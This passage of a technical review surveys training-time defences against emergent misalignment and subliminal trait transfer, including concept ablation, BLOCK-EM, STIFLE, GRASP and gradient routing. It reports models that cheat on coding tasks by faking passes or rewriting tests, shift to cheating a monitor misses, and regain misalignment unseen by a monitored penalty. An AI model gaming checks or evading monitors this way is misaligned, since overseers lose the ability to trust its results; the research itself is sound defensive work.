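The inoculated models wrote correct code for 60 to 67% of the programming problems, so they were still learning. Some of the improvement may come from the clean examples, which showed correct solutions. Even with clean examples, inoculation barely changed OLMo's sycophancy. In the harmful examples for sycophancy, the user's answer is always correct, so there is little visible sycophancy for a prompt to explain.

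No experiment described here has inoculated a student against a teacher's hidden disposition while the student learned something difficult from the same teacher. In all nine of Riché and colleagues' setups, the unwanted trait was plain to see in the data, and the owl test with prompts involved no useful skill. A test that combined the two would also have to try many prompts on the finished student, since prompts that resemble the one used in training can bring back an inoculated trait.

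## Blocking a disposition's internal direction during training

Inoculation switches an unwanted disposition on during training. A developer can instead try to block the disposition, for example by finding where the model represents malice and preventing training from using or strengthening that representation. The student then has to fit the teacher's data in some other way. But a malicious student would still fit the data better, so the protection fails if the student becomes malicious through a different representation.

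### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove chosen directions from the model's activations while it trains. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Find candidate directions.** Fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and analyse its activations.
2. **Choose the unwanted ones.** Read the texts on which each direction is most active, and pick those that seem to represent the unwanted concept.
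3. **Train again.** Start from the original model and remove the chosen directions from its activations throughout training.
4. **Stop removing them.** Run the finished model normally.

They tried two ways of finding directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the changes in the model's activations from before to after fine-tuning and finds the directions along which these changes vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a very large set. People can often tell from examples what a latent responds to.

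Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen directions. In the forward pass, training replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

and in the backward pass the gradient that reaches $h$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = (I - VV^\top)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h'}$$

Later layers therefore can't read anything along the chosen directions, and earlier layers get no signal through this point to write anything there.

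Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on the insecure-code data that causes emergent misalignment. Some of the directions they removed were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. When they used PCA to find the directions, misaligned answers fell by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. (The same summary also lists a factor of 10 for an unspecified model.) Models trained on fewer examples instead were much more misaligned when they wrote the same amount of insecure code, so the method does more than slow learning down. Removing random directions or the largest ones also worked less well than removing directions a person had picked.

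The developer doesn't need to know where the misalignment would show up. The team used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary chat prompts. A KL penalty on separate alignment data, by contrast, depends on choosing prompts close to those where the misalignment appears.

They also tried the method on multiple-choice tasks with a misleading cue in every training example. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but in training that pronoun always matched the gender stereotype for the person's profession. In another, each prompt contained two questions, each with its own set of answers, and the model had to learn to ignore one question. When the test reversed the cue, removing the right directions raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Sparse autoencoders did better than PCA on these tasks.

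Concept ablation failed when one question was about pronouns and the other about subject–verb agreement, because the team could not find separate directions for two such similar ideas. Developers might have the same difficulty when a disposition is close to the skill, for example if they want a model to learn careful medical advice but not needless refusal. Concept ablation also did worse than inoculation adapters in Riché and colleagues' comparison.

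### Why blocking and supplying can both work

Preventative steering adds the malice direction during training and concept ablation removes it, yet both can reduce malice afterwards. To see how in a toy case, let $a$ be how far the student's own activations extend along the malice direction. The student starts at $a = 0$ and fits the data best when its later layers receive a value of 10 along that direction.

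Ordinary training moves $a$ to 10. If the developer adds 8 during training, $a$ only has to reach 2, so the student is left at 2 once the developer stops adding 8. If the developer subtracts 8, $a$ has to reach 18, so the student ends up more malicious than with no defence. Under ablation, later layers receive 0 whatever $a$ is, so changing $a$ can't lower the loss and the student stays near 0.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) observed the harm from subtraction in real models. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen models on bad medical advice while steering the models away from a misalignment direction. This steering raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Steering with random vectors did not raise the rate above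 the baseline.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction can be counterproductive when the training data is openly harmful. But the toy case predicts harm only from subtracting a fixed amount, not from projecting the direction out. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that projecting the direction out lowered misalignment at both model sizes where Drake and Eberstadt tried it.

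Concept ablation can also add the trait by accident, because a model's average activation along a direction may not be zero. If the original model's activation along the malice direction is usually −5, setting it to 0 adds 5 units of malice, much as preventative steering would. A reader of Casademunt and colleagues' summary raised this objection, which *Persona Vectors* had also made, and Casademunt's team ran further tests to separate this effect from that of blocking the direction.

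In the first of the team's two models, removing the directions from the activations worked nearly as well when gradients could still flow along them, but blocking only the gradients did not work. In the second model, blocking only the gradients worked, but removing the directions from the activations while letting gradients flow did not. The team then replaced ablation with a constant steering vector. The vector that worked in the first model pointed the same way as the average change that ablation makes to the activations, while the one that worked in the second pointed the opposite way. So ablation was probably supplying misalignment in the first model and blocking it in the second. The team does not know why blocking gradients was enough only in the second model.

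The toy case also suggests a weakness of blocking. When the developer blocks malice, the student still fits the data badly, so training keeps favouring any other direction that would improve the fit. Supplying malice instead leaves the student little to gain from becoming malicious in another way. Blocking makes more sense when the student shouldn't use some information at all, such as a person's gender in a grammar question, because adding a constant amount of "male" or "female" would not teach the student to ignore gender.

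### Corridor regularisation

Liu and colleagues let the student use the trait direction but penalise the student for moving too far along it. They attribute subliminal learning to this drift. Before training, they write a fixed set of probe questions, each with some answers that show the trait (owls, for the owl preference) and some that don't (other animals).

They measure how probable the original model finds each answer under biased and neutral system prompts. From this they calculate a set of weights, $w$, that turns the log-probabilities of all the answers into a single number, which is higher under the biased prompts. If $\ell_\theta$ holds the student's log-probabilities, averaged per token, and $\ell_{\theta_0}$ holds the original model's, the student's drift is

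$$\delta = w^\top(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\theta_0})$$

and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[\max(0,\, \delta - \tau)^2 + \max(0,\, -\tau - \delta)^2\right]$$

The penalty is zero while the drift stays between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Outside this range, it grows with the square of the drift's distance from the nearest limit. Liu and colleagues set $\tau$ to one standard error, estimated from how much the original model's results vary between questions. They measured the drift every five training steps.

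The table shows how often, in percent, students of biased teachers expressed each trait after training on number sequences. The last column is the corridor's effect on accuracy compared with ordinary SFT, in percentage points.

| Student | Trait | Before training | Ordinary SFT | Corridor | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen | Cat | 1.7 | 6.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
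| Qwen | Dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 13.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen | Tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen | Whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen | Malicious answers | 0.0 | 29.5 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama | Owl | 1.0 | 17.8 | 0.6 | −4.3 |

The figures for ordinary SFT vary a lot between runs. The owl rate for Qwen was 30.7% in this set of three runs but 15.4% in another. The corridor's results were steadier, at about 2% in both. For Llama, the corridor also lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.2 points on the other four animals, although ordinary SFT had left those preferences below 1%. A developer who applied it to Llama as a precaution would usually have lost accuracy for no benefit.

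Accuracy here means reproducing the teacher's numbers, so it doesn't show whether a student would keep a useful skill. The corridor also worked when the teacher's data were mathematical solutions, reducing the owl rate from 18.7% to 1.5%.

A KL penalty reduced accuracy much more than the corridor did. Liu and colleagues had to raise the penalty's weight to 5 to get malicious answers below the corridor's 6.4%. At that weight, the rate fell to 3.6%, but accuracy dropped by 12.3 points. The next weaker penalty lowered accuracy by almost nine points and suppressed malicious answers less than the corridor did, so matching the corridor's suppression would probably lower accuracy by between 9 and 12 points.

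It is less clear that the corridor works because it follows the right direction. When Liu and colleagues penalised movement along a random direction perpendicular to the owl direction, 13.0% of answers still named the owl. But when they built the direction from the same questions with shuffled animal labels, the rate fell to 2.6%, almost as low as the 2.0% with correct labels, even though the student still drifted noticeably along the true owl direction.

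One explanation is that the corridor constrains the student's answers, since the drift is calculated from output probabilities, not internal activations. This makes it similar to Azarbal and colleagues' KL penalty on separate alignment data, reduced to one number. Keeping the student's answers about animals roughly unchanged may be enough to stop the owl preference, even with the wrong weights.

The choice of questions matters more for some traits than for others. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the probe questions, they found much the same direction for owls, tigers and whales, partial agreement for cats, and unstable results for dogs. The corridor also controlled the dog preference least well among Qwen's animals. A developer can constrain several traits at once. With a teacher that had both a malicious disposition and a preference for owls, a joint corridor reduced malicious answers from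 43.1% to zero and the owl rate from 21.3% to 1.7%. But each trait needs its own questions, so the method can't protect against a disposition the developer hasn't thought of.

### BLOCK-EM

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use the latents of a sparse autoencoder to prevent emergent misalignment. Latents whose activity changes during harmful training don't necessarily cause the misalignment, so they select the ones to block by experiment:

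1. Train a misaligned copy of the model, run it and the original on 44 test prompts, and keep the 250 latents whose activity rose most and the 250 whose activity fell most.
2. Steer with each latent to see whether it makes the original model misaligned and whether the reverse makes the misaligned copy behave better.
3. Repeat this for the best candidates at different strengths, rejecting any strength that makes more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the 20 latents with the largest effect.

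Let $z_k$ be the activity of latent $k$ in the student and $z_k^0$ its activity in the original model on the same text. If $K^+$ contains the latents that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+}\max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2\right]$$

averaged over the tokens of the training responses. The student pays nothing for moving a latent away from misalignment, or for changing any of the roughly 131,000 latents that aren't on the list.

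Ordinary SFT of Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice made 40% of its answers to general questions misaligned. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. The penalty applies at layer 20 of 32 and can't directly constrain the layers after it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those later layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

The latents found with financial advice also worked in six other domains, from health advice to vulnerable code. At a moderate strength, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average and increased incoherence by 2.7 percentage points. The students still gave the bad advice they were trained to give, with a relative drop of only 4%. In this test, BLOCK-EM gave a better trade-off than a KL penalty, inoculation prompts or preventative steering. Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, and choosing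 latents only by how much their activity changed was much less effective than testing them by steering.

### How misalignment came back

All of these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two passes with a penalty weight of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, close to the rate without the defence. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 latents were still under control, and a developer monitoring only the penalty would not have detected the misalignment.

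Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for why misalignment returned. A change in the latents' meaning during training is less likely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the student's activations well. Misalignment also returned when they froze the layers after the penalty, so it doesn't depend on those layers learning to produce it on their own. It disappeared when they replaced the student's layer-20 activations with the original model's at every token the student generated, so the misaligned signal must already be present by layer 20.

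The remaining explanation is that the student had started to use other directions in the same layer. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the student whose misalignment had returned, they found 20 latents that could still steer it, with about 60% of the effect of the original set. Blocking a combined set of 100 latents kept misalignment lower during long training. But larger sets tended to make the student worse at its task, and a strong penalty on many latents could destabilise training.

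The same problem could affect the corridor. Liu and colleagues' students made ten passes through their data without regaining the owl preference, but a student may have fewer other ways to learn an owl preference than to learn broad misalignment, so the two cases aren't closely comparable. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a student could get around a fixed direction with longer training.

### Whether a disposition has one location

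These defences work best if a disposition has one stable location, because a developer can then find it once and block it in every later training run. BLOCK-EM's success across domains supports the idea of a stable location, but the method had to block a group of latents. Misalignment fell sharply only when the set grew from 10 to about 13, and the three added latents did little by themselves.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the directions that different harmful datasets produce in the same model. In OLMo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). The format of the data seems to matter as much as its subject. In Qwen, when the bad medical advice was rewritten as code, the direction it produced had a similarity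 of only 0.46 to the original direction.

Removing the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. An OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. The directions were removed after training, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of blocking them during training. Still, a developer should at least find the direction again for each new kind of data.

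Nadaf found more agreement with a different measurement. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The resulting directions overlapped strongly across four subjects, including code. These results are compatible, because a model could represent a reckless speaker in much the same way across subjects while training on different datasets moves it along different directions.

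Projecting Nadaf's directions out of the activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out random directions had no effect. However, the student also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for this fell from 0.90 to 0.00. This is partly because both results use the same measure of alignment, so anything that improves every answer also lowers the score for the narrow task. But students trained with concept ablation and BLOCK-EM kept most of the narrow behaviour. The directions for a reckless speaker may be needed for reckless advice on any subject. If so, blocking them might interfere little with learning mathematics, though Nadaf did not test this.

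Removing the same directions from a student that was already misaligned prevented only 36% of its misaligned answers. The directions were apparently necessary for the disposition to form but accounted for only part of it afterwards. Alternatively, removing directions after training may be less effective than blocking them during training.

Nadaf also tried to block changes to the student's weights that would write along these directions. This had almost no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This is possibly because the original model already contains weights that write along these directions, and training only has to change the inputs to those weights. A developer can therefore find where a disposition appears in the activations without knowing which weight changes produced it.

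## Separating skill from disposition in the weight updates

A weight update is the difference between the student's parameters before and after training. If the update were the sum of a part that carries the skill and a part that carries the disposition, a developer could remove the disposition by subtracting its part. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss without computing such a split, and the easiest way to lower the loss often changes behaviour far beyond the training data.

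### Why training prefers the general solution

A student trained on bad medical advice can learn to give bad advice only about medicine (the narrow solution) or about everything (the general solution). Both solutions can fit the training data equally well because it contains only medical questions.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They measured efficiency, which is how far a solution lowers the loss for a given size of weight change, and stability, which is how well the loss stays low after small disturbances to the weights. By these measures the general solution is much easier to reach, according to the summary by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

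A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose the data requires a shift of 1 toward bad advice. The student can produce it with a constant $b$, which acts on every question, or with a weight $w$ on an internal feature that responds only to medicine. If the feature has a value of 0.5 on medical questions, the total shift on those questions is

$$b + 0.5w$$

Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, changes $b$ twice as fast as $w$ and stops at $b = 0.8$ and $w = 0.4$. On other subjects the feature is zero, so the student still shifts by 0.8 toward bad advice. The narrow solution, $b = 0$ and $w = 2$, fits the data just as well but requires a change more than twice as large.

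If the medical feature had a value of 2 instead, training would stop at $b = 0.2$ and $w = 0.4$, and little of the bad advice would spread. In this example, the spread depends on how sharply the student distinguishes the training subject from others. Zhang and colleagues found a compatible pattern in real models. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning tended to shift both.

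Changing the learning rate during training did not lead to the narrow solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* covers 29 learning-rate schedules for one model and one dataset of risky financial advice. None clearly improved general alignment while fitting the data as well or better. Apparent exceptions shrank as Zhang and colleagues tested the models on more questions.

Nadaf measured whether the first training step would make misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely relative to aligned ones. For 69% of the prompt groups, a step on insecure code did this more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared, and a step on ordinary chat had an even stronger effect in the same direction. The intent behind the data therefore affects training from the start, but most of the first step's effect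 must have other causes.

### Comparing updates from several datasets

If training mixes the disposition with the skill, the developer has to find the disposition's part of the weight update afterwards. One idea is to use the model's original alignment training as a guide. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this on Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the main directions of the alignment training.

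Removing the main directions of alignment training lowered both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. Compared with removing random directions, it lowered accuracy faster and harmfulness at a similar rate. Any change along these main directions seems to have a large effect, whether good or bad.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares several updates instead. Its method, STIFLE, trains a fresh copy of the same base model on each of $m$ datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks, which gives the updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$. A trait that the teacher brings to all its writing should appear in every update to about the same extent, while the skills should vary with the task. The developer doesn't need to know what the trait is.

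The method computes the average update and the scatter matrix, which records how the updates vary around that average:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta_j, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j - \bar{\Delta})(\Delta_j - \bar{\Delta})^\top$$

The estimate of the trait's direction is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\|S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}\|}$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $S$ shrinks the directions in which the updates disagree. In the experiments, $S$ would have about 20 million rows, but it is computed from only nine updates. Egan and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of $S$ and reduce the calculation to a nine-by-nine matrix.

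They prove that the estimate is close to the trait under three assumptions:

- **Consistency.** The trait is present in every update with the same sign, and its strength varies much less, relative to its average, than the strength of any shared skill.
- **Independence.** Across datasets, the strength of the trait is uncorrelated with the strength of each skill.
- **Variety.** The parts of the updates that are peculiar to each task cancel out in the average and vary independently of the trait and the shared skills, whose own strengths vary at least a little.

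To state the theorem, let $c_j(v)$ be the strength of direction $v$ in update $j$, and $\bar{c}(v)$ its average. The inconsistency of the direction is

$$\rho(v) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\bar{c}(v)^2}$$

If the skill's part of the average update is at least as large as the trait's, the share of the estimate's squared length that lies off the trait is at most

$$\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{trait}}}{\rho_{\text{skill}}}\right)^2$$

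plus a small error that depends on how closely the assumptions hold. Here $\rho_{\text{skill}}$ is the inconsistency of the most consistent skill.

Consider three datasets and two perpendicular directions, one for the trait and one for a skill:

| Direction | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Skill | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.67 |

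The average update is mostly skill, with the trait making up $1^2/(1^2 + 3^2)$, or 10%, of its squared length. The two strengths are uncorrelated, so applying $S^{-1}$ divides each average by its variance. The trait's component becomes $1/0.02 = 50$ and the skill's becomes $3/2.67 \approx 1.1$. The trait now makes up more than 99.9% of the estimate's squared length.

A small error in the direction can matter when the skill is large. Removing this estimate from the first update hardly changes the skill, which goes from 5 to 4.97. But the trait goes from 1.1 to about −0.1, because the estimate's small skill component makes the subtraction slightly too big. The developer may therefore need to adjust how much to remove.

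### Ten tasks and nine animals

Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on animal preferences. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B prompted to love one of nine animals, and each student was a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the same model. They took number sequences, code and mathematical reasoning from earlier work on subliminal learning, and added common-sense questions, news summaries, and lists of colours, human names, chemical elements, musical instruments and minerals.

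Students picked up at least some of their teachers' preferences from every task, and all nine from lists of names. With news summaries, one student chose the whale nearly 100% of the time, but the preference for giraffes did not transfer. Some name lists hinted at the preference directly, as when a teacher that preferred lions often wrote "Lionel" and "Leo", which a judge model then filtered out.

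For each task, Egan and colleagues estimated the trait's direction from the other nine adapters, then removed some of it from the adapter for that task. If $\Delta$ is the adapter's update, the edited model is

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\langle\Delta, \hat{u}\rangle\hat{u}$$

where $\alpha = 0$ changes nothing and $\alpha = 1$ removes everything along the estimated direction. They report that in every task some value between 0 and 1 removed the preference while maintaining performance, although they had no suitable performance measure for code. Since each estimate came only from other tasks, the direction must reflect something that the tasks have in common.

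Choosing $\alpha$ this way requires a test for the trait, which a developer doesn't have for an unknown disposition. Egan and colleagues suggest raising $\alpha$ far above 1 to find out what the direction represents. With $\alpha$ between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even when they asked about its least favourite animal or unrelated facts, such as the capital of France. A developer who saw this could guess the trait and write a test for it. At still higher values, the model produced nonsense.

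The formula doesn't fully explain why the model mentions the animal more at values above 1. Those values reverse the trait's component, which might be expected to make the model avoid the animal. The direction may control how prominent the animal is as well as whether the model likes it. Tan and colleagues suggested something similar when a prompt about hating owls inoculated a student against loving them.

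### What else could be consistent

STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait. The direction represents whatever the updates share most consistently, which could be a formatting habit or a useful skill that every task needs. Egan and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to screen for traits that a person should then inspect.

The animal experiments make this problem easier than it would be in practice. The teacher had the same weights as the base model, so it had little skill that the student lacked. For the lists, "performance" meant following the required format. A much stronger teacher might teach careful reasoning in all ten tasks, and careful reasoning could then be as consistent as the trait.

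Some evidence suggests that broad misalignment also has a shared form. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads, which move information between tokens, by their association with misalignment in three fine-tunes of a small Qwen model. Three of the top five heads were the same in every fine-tune. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a case where a few aligned examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, largely because of a difference in response length. If all of a teacher's data shared a superficial feature like length, STIFLE might find that feature instead of the disposition.

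All of the STIFLE results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, at an adapter rank where preferences for some animals transfer more readily than others. The same prompt gave the teacher its preference in every task, which makes the consistency assumption more likely to hold. Egan and colleagues haven't tested the method on malice or on a disposition that appears only in certain contexts. They also don't report how it compares with removing the plain average update, so the experiments don't show how much the inverse scatter matrix adds.

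### Working from a single update

A developer with only one dataset can't check which parts of an update are consistent across tasks. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, rely on size instead. Their method, GRASP, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a LoRA adapter in the ordinary way.
2. In each adapted matrix, find the largest rank-one piece of the update, with output direction $u$ and input direction $v$.
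3. Discard the adapter and train a new one, removing that piece from the gradient $g$ at every step:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

Nief and colleagues found that the largest piece carries most of an animal preference. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain when it should carry a disposition more generally. Suppose every example pushes the weights toward the disposition in the same direction, with average strength $a$. The task's average push has strength $t$, spread about evenly over $r$ directions. With enough data, the match between the largest piece and the disposition, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

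$$1 - \frac{2t}{a\sqrt{r}}$$

If the task's push is half as strong as the disposition's and covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8.

GRASP therefore assumes that the disposition dominates the update, while STIFLE's theorem covers dispositions smaller than the skill. A malicious teacher's data might suit GRASP if an aligned student predicts the malice less well than the code. If the disposition is weak, or a natural part of the task, the bound becomes useless. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this appropriate, since the method shouldn't flag anything as unusual in those cases. But every update has a largest piece, and removing it will damage the skill if that piece carries it.

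They tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter model with the insecure-code data. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers to general questions that were misaligned, and how often the model wrote insecure code on new programming tasks, the narrow behaviour it was supposed to learn.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation with PCA | 0.5 | 84.8 |
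| Concept ablation with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Removing a labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Removing a labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

The labelled direction came from comparing activations on aligned and misaligned answers. With this direction removed from the gradients, misalignment returned on the second pass, much as it did in long BLOCK-EM runs. With GRASP, misalignment stayed at zero for three passes, while the model learned the narrow behaviour almost fully. The GRASP experiments don't show whether misalignment would return later.

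Nadaf also projected directions out of the weight gradients and found no effect. This may be because Nadaf's directions came from activations in the original model, while GRASP takes its directions from the weight change that training made, including the inputs the change responds to. Azarbal and colleagues' gradient projection also worked against sycophancy, but it needed separate alignment data to choose the direction.

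In a test closer to ordinary data, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. The model's probability of giving right-leaning answers on other political topics rose from 34% to 47% with ordinary training, but only to 40% with GRASP. Both methods made the model's financial advice worse, so there was no gain in skill for GRASP to preserve. On a scale from 0 to 5, the quality of the advice fell from 1.69 to 0.77 with ordinary training and to 0.99 with GRASP.

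### Giving the disposition its own parameters

A developer can also decide before training where the student should store a disposition. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to do this by controlling which weights learn from which examples. They call the procedure expand, route, ablate:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
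2. **Route.** Train on all the data, but when an example has the unwanted label, let it update mainly the new neurons.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on good data to repair the damage.

Routing changes only the backward pass. If $h$ is the output of some neurons and $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros, the layer computes

$$M \odot h + (1-M) \odot \mathrm{stopgrad}(h)$$

where $\mathrm{stopgrad}$ leaves the value of $h$ unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. All neurons still help predict the text, but only those with a mask of one learn from that example.

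In an early test, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to write about forests. They used keywords to label the forest stories, then hid some of the labels. With incomplete labels, routing removed more of the ability than deleting the labelled stories and retraining did, though the model also became worse at other stories.

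They attribute this advantage to absorption. Once the new neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help predict unlabelled forest stories. This leaves less error for the rest of the model to correct, so the rest of the model learns less about forests. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) supports this explanation with gradient measurements, in which unlabelled examples of the unwanted kind mostly updated the parameters set aside for that kind.

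The early experiments studied knowledge and simple behaviour in models trained from scratch. A developer who distills a model starts from an existing student, whose weights already contain much of what it needs for both good and bad behaviour.

### Gradient routing in a trained model

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, which adapts routing to this situation. GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons beside each feed-forward layer. One set, the retain adapter, is meant to learn the skill, and the other, the forget adapter, is meant to absorb the unwanted behaviour.

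Flagged examples update only the forget adapter, at double strength to make up for the frozen retain adapter. Most other examples update both adapters. In a small share of updates, called anchor updates, the student uses and updates only the retain adapter, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated behaviours less well than extra neurons did. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix produce $W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. If both could change freely, the loss would have the same gradient for each, so every unflagged example would train both in the same way. Extra neurons don't have this problem because they have their own internal values.

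Their supervised experiment resembles distillation from a stronger teacher. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of frontier models carrying out programming tasks through a command line. In half of the records, the teacher had cheated, for example by getting a task marked as passed without doing it. Ward and colleagues flagged only a random fifth of the cheating records, so about 44% of the unflagged records contained cheating.

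Ward and colleagues then tested the students on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to cheat. The GRAFT student never cheated, while the untrained model and a student trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30% of tasks. The GRAFT student solved about as many tasks honestly as the student trained on honest records did. When they trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the student cheated on about 80% of tasks.

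Without the prompt asking for cheating, GRAFT's advantage disappeared. With most methods, the model cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. These included the method that deleted an adapter without routing, with which the model also solved more tasks honestly than with GRAFT. The clearest evidence for routing is therefore the difference between 80% and zero when the prompt asks for cheating. Each result comes from a single training run, however, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that never cheating when told to may not be desirable in practice, because the model is then not following its user's instructions.

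### When the labels are incomplete

The problem is easier when a random fifth of the cheating is flagged than in most real situations, because the flagged examples represent the rest. A real monitor tends to miss certain kinds of misconduct altogether. Ward and colleagues tested this case by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write arithmetic expressions that passed a test. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes or by removing a constraint from the test. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

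When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model learned to remove the constraint instead, and did so in about 26% of its attempts. During GRAFT training, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the model cheated in 1.6% of attempts, down from 4.7% before GRAFT training. The rate at which it solved the problems honestly had risen by about 16 percentage points.

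Penalties taught the model to avoid detection because detection affected its reward. In GRAFT, flags determine only which weights learn, so the model gains nothing by switching to a kind of cheating the monitor misses. This advantage doesn't apply to supervised distillation, where the training data is fixed. There, an unflagged example still trains the retain adapter, and the method works only if the forget adapter accounts for enough of the bad behaviour.

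The forget adapter can do this in two ways. It can make unflagged cheating more likely, which leaves the retain adapter less to learn, as with an inoculation adapter. It may also absorb more of each update because it already contains the relevant features. GRAFT did better than inoculation adapters in the supervised experiment, which suggests that making cheating more likely isn't the whole explanation. But Ward and colleagues found little support for absorption in their own measurements.

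Both explanations require the flagged behaviour to resemble the unflagged behaviour. In a toy task, a small model could earn extra reward by adding words such as "indeed" and "actually" to its sums. GRAFT eliminated the habit when the monitor detected "indeed" but not the other words. When Ward and colleagues had the monitor detect the other words but not "indeed", the model used the forbidden words about 60% of the time, even with the forget adapter deleted.

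The forget adapter also learns some of the skill from unflagged examples, and that learning is lost when the developer deletes the adapter. This could explain Africa and Holmes's failed run, where deleting the parameters that held the bad behaviour left a model that could hardly write correct code. In Ward and colleagues' toy tasks, leaving out the anchor updates reduced task performance to nearly zero in two of six cases.

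In subliminal learning, the data contains nothing obvious to flag, and flagging everything the teacher wrote would train the skill into the forget adapter too. STIFLE works without these labels but requires several datasets from the same teacher and a trait that is consistent across them.

### Dispositions that a skill depends on

Some dispositions help a model perform the task. An agent that keeps trying after its first attempts fail will probably solve more difficult programming problems, but the same persistence could lead it to look for a workaround when someone denies it permission. A model that never takes risks might be poor at research, where many promising ideas fail.

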